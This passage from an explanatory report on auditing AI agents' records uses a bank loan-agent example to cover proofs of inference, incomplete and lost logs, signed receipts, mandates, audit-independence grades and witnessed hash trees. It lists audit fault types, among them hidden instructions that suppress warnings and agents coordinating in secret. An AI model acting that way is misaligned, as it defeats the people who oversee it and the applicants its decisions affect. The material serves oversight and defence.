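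Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one from the company Attestable that handles 53 fragments per second with a 31-billion-parameter model on a single processor. At that speed, a 500-fragment recommendation would take about nine seconds, so proving every loan recommendation no longer looks unrealistic. The speeds reported for different systems are not directly comparable, because they come from different hardware and security settings.

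Lighter methods give up some certainty for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof for a seven-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The paper's own protocol needed about six milliseconds to commit to the computation, but its guarantee is weaker.

Like any record of the inference path, such a proof ends at the output.

### An unaltered record may still be incomplete

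*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a genuine record that misleads. A verification company had fingerprinted 3,413 public web addresses, some more than once. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own limit. The fingerprint of such a page is correct, but even if the company signed it, had it witnessed and attested the hardware that made it, it would be evidence only about the beginning of the page.

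At the bank, the document reader might stop after ten pages of a bank statement whose eleventh page shows a second salary. The log would hold an authentic fingerprint of those ten pages, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a fingerprint of the whole statement. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the reading finished, which set of items it came from, and what the company left out and why. Without this information, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the system observed.

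Records can also be lost by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out each action and links its records of those decisions in a chain. In one setup, the database confirmed that each record was saved slightly before writing it to disk. When Shaw crashed the database in five runs, the records of seven decisions that the agent's software had already received were lost, but every chain still passed verification. An agent could therefore send a refund or a refusal letter based on an approval that no longer appears in any record.

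The remedy is to withhold each answer until its record is safely on disk. With this rule in force, Shaw ran 70 tests and caused 13 kinds of failure, including crashes, network breaks and full storage. Among 155,946 requests, Shaw found no decision that reached the client but was missing from the chain. Shaw checked this by comparing the chain with the clients' own notes of what they had received, because the chain alone could not reveal such a loss.

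The chain also contained records of actions that may never have happened. In 287 cases the software recorded a decision but the client received no answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor therefore can't treat a recorded permission to send a letter as proof that the letter was sent, so the software that sends letters has to record that itself.

On one laptop, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for a single customer. If a loan agent took 7,200 actions a day, the system could handle them in about two minutes at that rate. The customer also has to choose what happens when the log is unavailable. By default, the product that Shaw tested let the action go ahead and made a note on the client's side. The bank should change this default for refusal letters, so that they wait until the log is available, but keep it for the hold button,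 which has to work even if the log is down.

### Receipts and mandates

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a research prototype that returns a signed receipt for every automated policy decision. The receipt identifies the request and the record, and shows whether the record is safely on disk. Whoever keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, so an operator can't pretend that it never existed. At the bank, the software company's customer could use the receipt as evidence against the company.

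Beshane measured how much the prototype slows down when it waits for the disk, which is the safer option. Without waiting, it issued 27,193 receipts per second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited each time, it issued about 242 per second and the delay rose to 16 milliseconds. Building and signing a hash tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Beshane had published an earlier version with performance claims that the released prototype did not reproduce. The current version omits the earlier one's unrelated proof component.

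Beshane writes that logging can support oversight under Article 14 but does not satisfy that article by itself. The receipts also do not prove that a model ran, and without an outside witness they cannot stop someone who controls the signing key from keeping two versions of the record.

Unlike a receipt, which records what the software decided, a *mandate* records in advance what a person allowed it to do. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed document that lists which tools an AI agent may use, within what limits, for how long and on whose behalf. Software between the agent and its tools enforces the mandate. The head of consumer lending could sign the loan agent's approval rules in this form. When the software prompts an officer to confirm a refusal, it would show the relevant clause next to the action.

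The mandate would help auditors because it names the person who decided which actions could run unattended. If the agent passes work to another agent, it cannot grant more authority than it has or drop a required confirmation. Racioppi also plans to date the log with *qualified timestamps*, which EU law presumes accurate.

Nobody has measured any of this yet. Racioppi presents a design and a plan to evaluate it, including by measuring how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the task. Racioppi describes the mapping to Article 14 as indicative and not legal advice, and acknowledges that limits on an agent restrict its authority but cannot supply judgment.

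### Grading the independence of an audit

Good records are of limited use if the auditor reports to the bank's lending manager or uses AI tools with the same blind spots as the loan system. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit three separate grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | The auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team that runs the system | Same model version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
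| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | The provider's logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI, or checks that anyone can repeat without AI | Records from attested hardware, or with a proof of the computation |

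The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved good result needs to corrupt only one part of the audit. If the bank's internal auditors used an AI reviewer built on the loan system's own model and relied on the provider's logs, they would score 1, 0 and 1, for an overall grade of 0. A person who rereads the files by hand shares no model with the system and scores 3 on technology for that check, so the bank can fix its worst grade without buying software.

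#### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from assumed values that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This is their paper's best-known result, but they did not measure any audits.

The audited agent and the auditors' AI each miss 10% of faults. They share a model family, and the paper assumes that 90% of their misses come from shared blind spots, so the auditors' AI catches only 9.9% of the faults that the audited agent misses. The paper also assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which means that 5.9% of the faults the audited agent misses are caught and reported (0.6 × 9.9%). With other plausible values for the two assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

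The figure covers two of the four kinds of fault in the model: hidden instructions that suppress a warning, and duplicate invoices with altered payment details. The result is zero for the other two, an operator who rewrites the log and secret coordination between the agents, because the model assumes that ordinary provider logs contain no usable trace of them. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, and it does not cover a team that rereads loan files or plants errors.

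The overall grade can also hide large differences. In the same model, an internal team with fully independent technology and ordinary logs gets an overall grade of 1 and finds none of its worst-case faults. With witnessed logs, the same team still gets a 1 but finds 51.6% of them. That is more than the 45.8% found by an audit graded 2 on everything, so a bank should publish all three grades rather than rely on the lowest. Moving from witnessed logs to attested hardware made no difference for any of the four faults. It would help only against a provider that invents records from the start.

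Ghanem and Al-Bander call for an experiment that measures how many deliberately planted faults are found under each arrangement. Until someone runs it, the grades are a sensible checklist for an audit contract, but the contract should not include the percentages.

### Splitting custody of the loan records

No company in the loan example should be the only holder of a record that it might want to change. The companies can divide the records like this:

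| Record | Who writes it | Who else holds something |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, model requested and tool replies | Software company | The bank receives a daily copy |
| Model version that ran | Model supplier | The software company receives a daily copy |
| Screen, officer's authority, decision and reason | Bank | The software company receives fingerprints only |
| Refusal letter | Bank's letter software | The applicant has the letter |
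| Root of each company's log | Each company | The witness signs and dates it |

On 14 March, officer 4 confirms the refusal at 10:42:05. At 10:55 the bank's software builds a tree from the past hour's entries and sends the root to the witness. The software releases the 11:00 letters once the witness returns the signed root. It could also print the decision's fingerprint at the foot of the letter, so that the applicant has a receipt. The entry for sending the letter goes into the next hour's tree.

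When the applicant complains on 6 October, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint of the bank's record and uses it to work out the root of the tree. If the result matches the root that the witness signed in March, nobody has changed the record since 10:55 that day. Suppose the software company now produces a log in which the prompt contains €2,400. The bank's copy from March contains €240, and its fingerprint leads to the software company's witnessed root. The new version's fingerprint does not, which settles the dispute about who dropped the zero.

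The bank could still change an entry in the 13 minutes before it sent the root. Sending roots more often would shorten this period. A manager could also log in as officer 4 and create a false confirmation on the spot, which the witness would protect like any other entry. If the software company's server separately logs each time the bank's screen requests a recommendation, a confirmation with no matching request would stand out. This check fails if the bank and the software company agree on a false story beforehand.

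*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) suggests two further rules. The companies should specify in advance who writes each record that a claim depends on, and the auditor should call a claim undecidable if required evidence is missing. For the bank, if the supplier's log were missing, the auditor would say that nobody can tell which model ran, and would not count this as a pass.

Sending fingerprints instead of documents protects applicants only if the bank adds a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, because a decision has few possible values, anyone could fingerprint "grant" and "refuse" and see which one matches. The bank can later delete a payslip on schedule and keep its fingerprint, so the rest of the tree stays verifiable.

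### Is this excessive?

The AI Act does not require any of this. Article 12 requires automatic logs but not tamper evidence, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. They also think a conventional audit is enough for software that only scores applications for a human decision-maker. The bank's present system fits that description well.

A bank with a limited budget should first record the right facts and test its officers, because falsified logs are probably not its most likely problem. Application 2051 went wrong because an officer overlooked a payslip, and a witnessed record would not have prevented that, only preserved a record of it. A hash chain would not have helped Uber in Amsterdam either, because the company had too little evidence about its reviewers.

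A chain and a witness take very little computing power. The bank's main expenses are contracts, key management and someone to maintain the software. It can limit them by protecting only the records that a dispute would depend on: refusals, overrides, changes to officers' authority, and uses of the hold button. An applicant's lawyer also has most reason to doubt these records, because the bank wrote them about itself. The bank has to start before a complaint arrives, because it can't get a witness's signature for a past date.

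Attested hardware is worth requesting if the supplier already offers it, mainly to show which model ran. Zero-knowledge proofs for each recommendation would add little at present, because the bank's disputes are more likely to be about the payslip and what the officer did than about whether someone secretly swapped the model. The proofs would be more useful if the loan system became an agent that paid out money by itself, because the logs might then be the only record of what happened.
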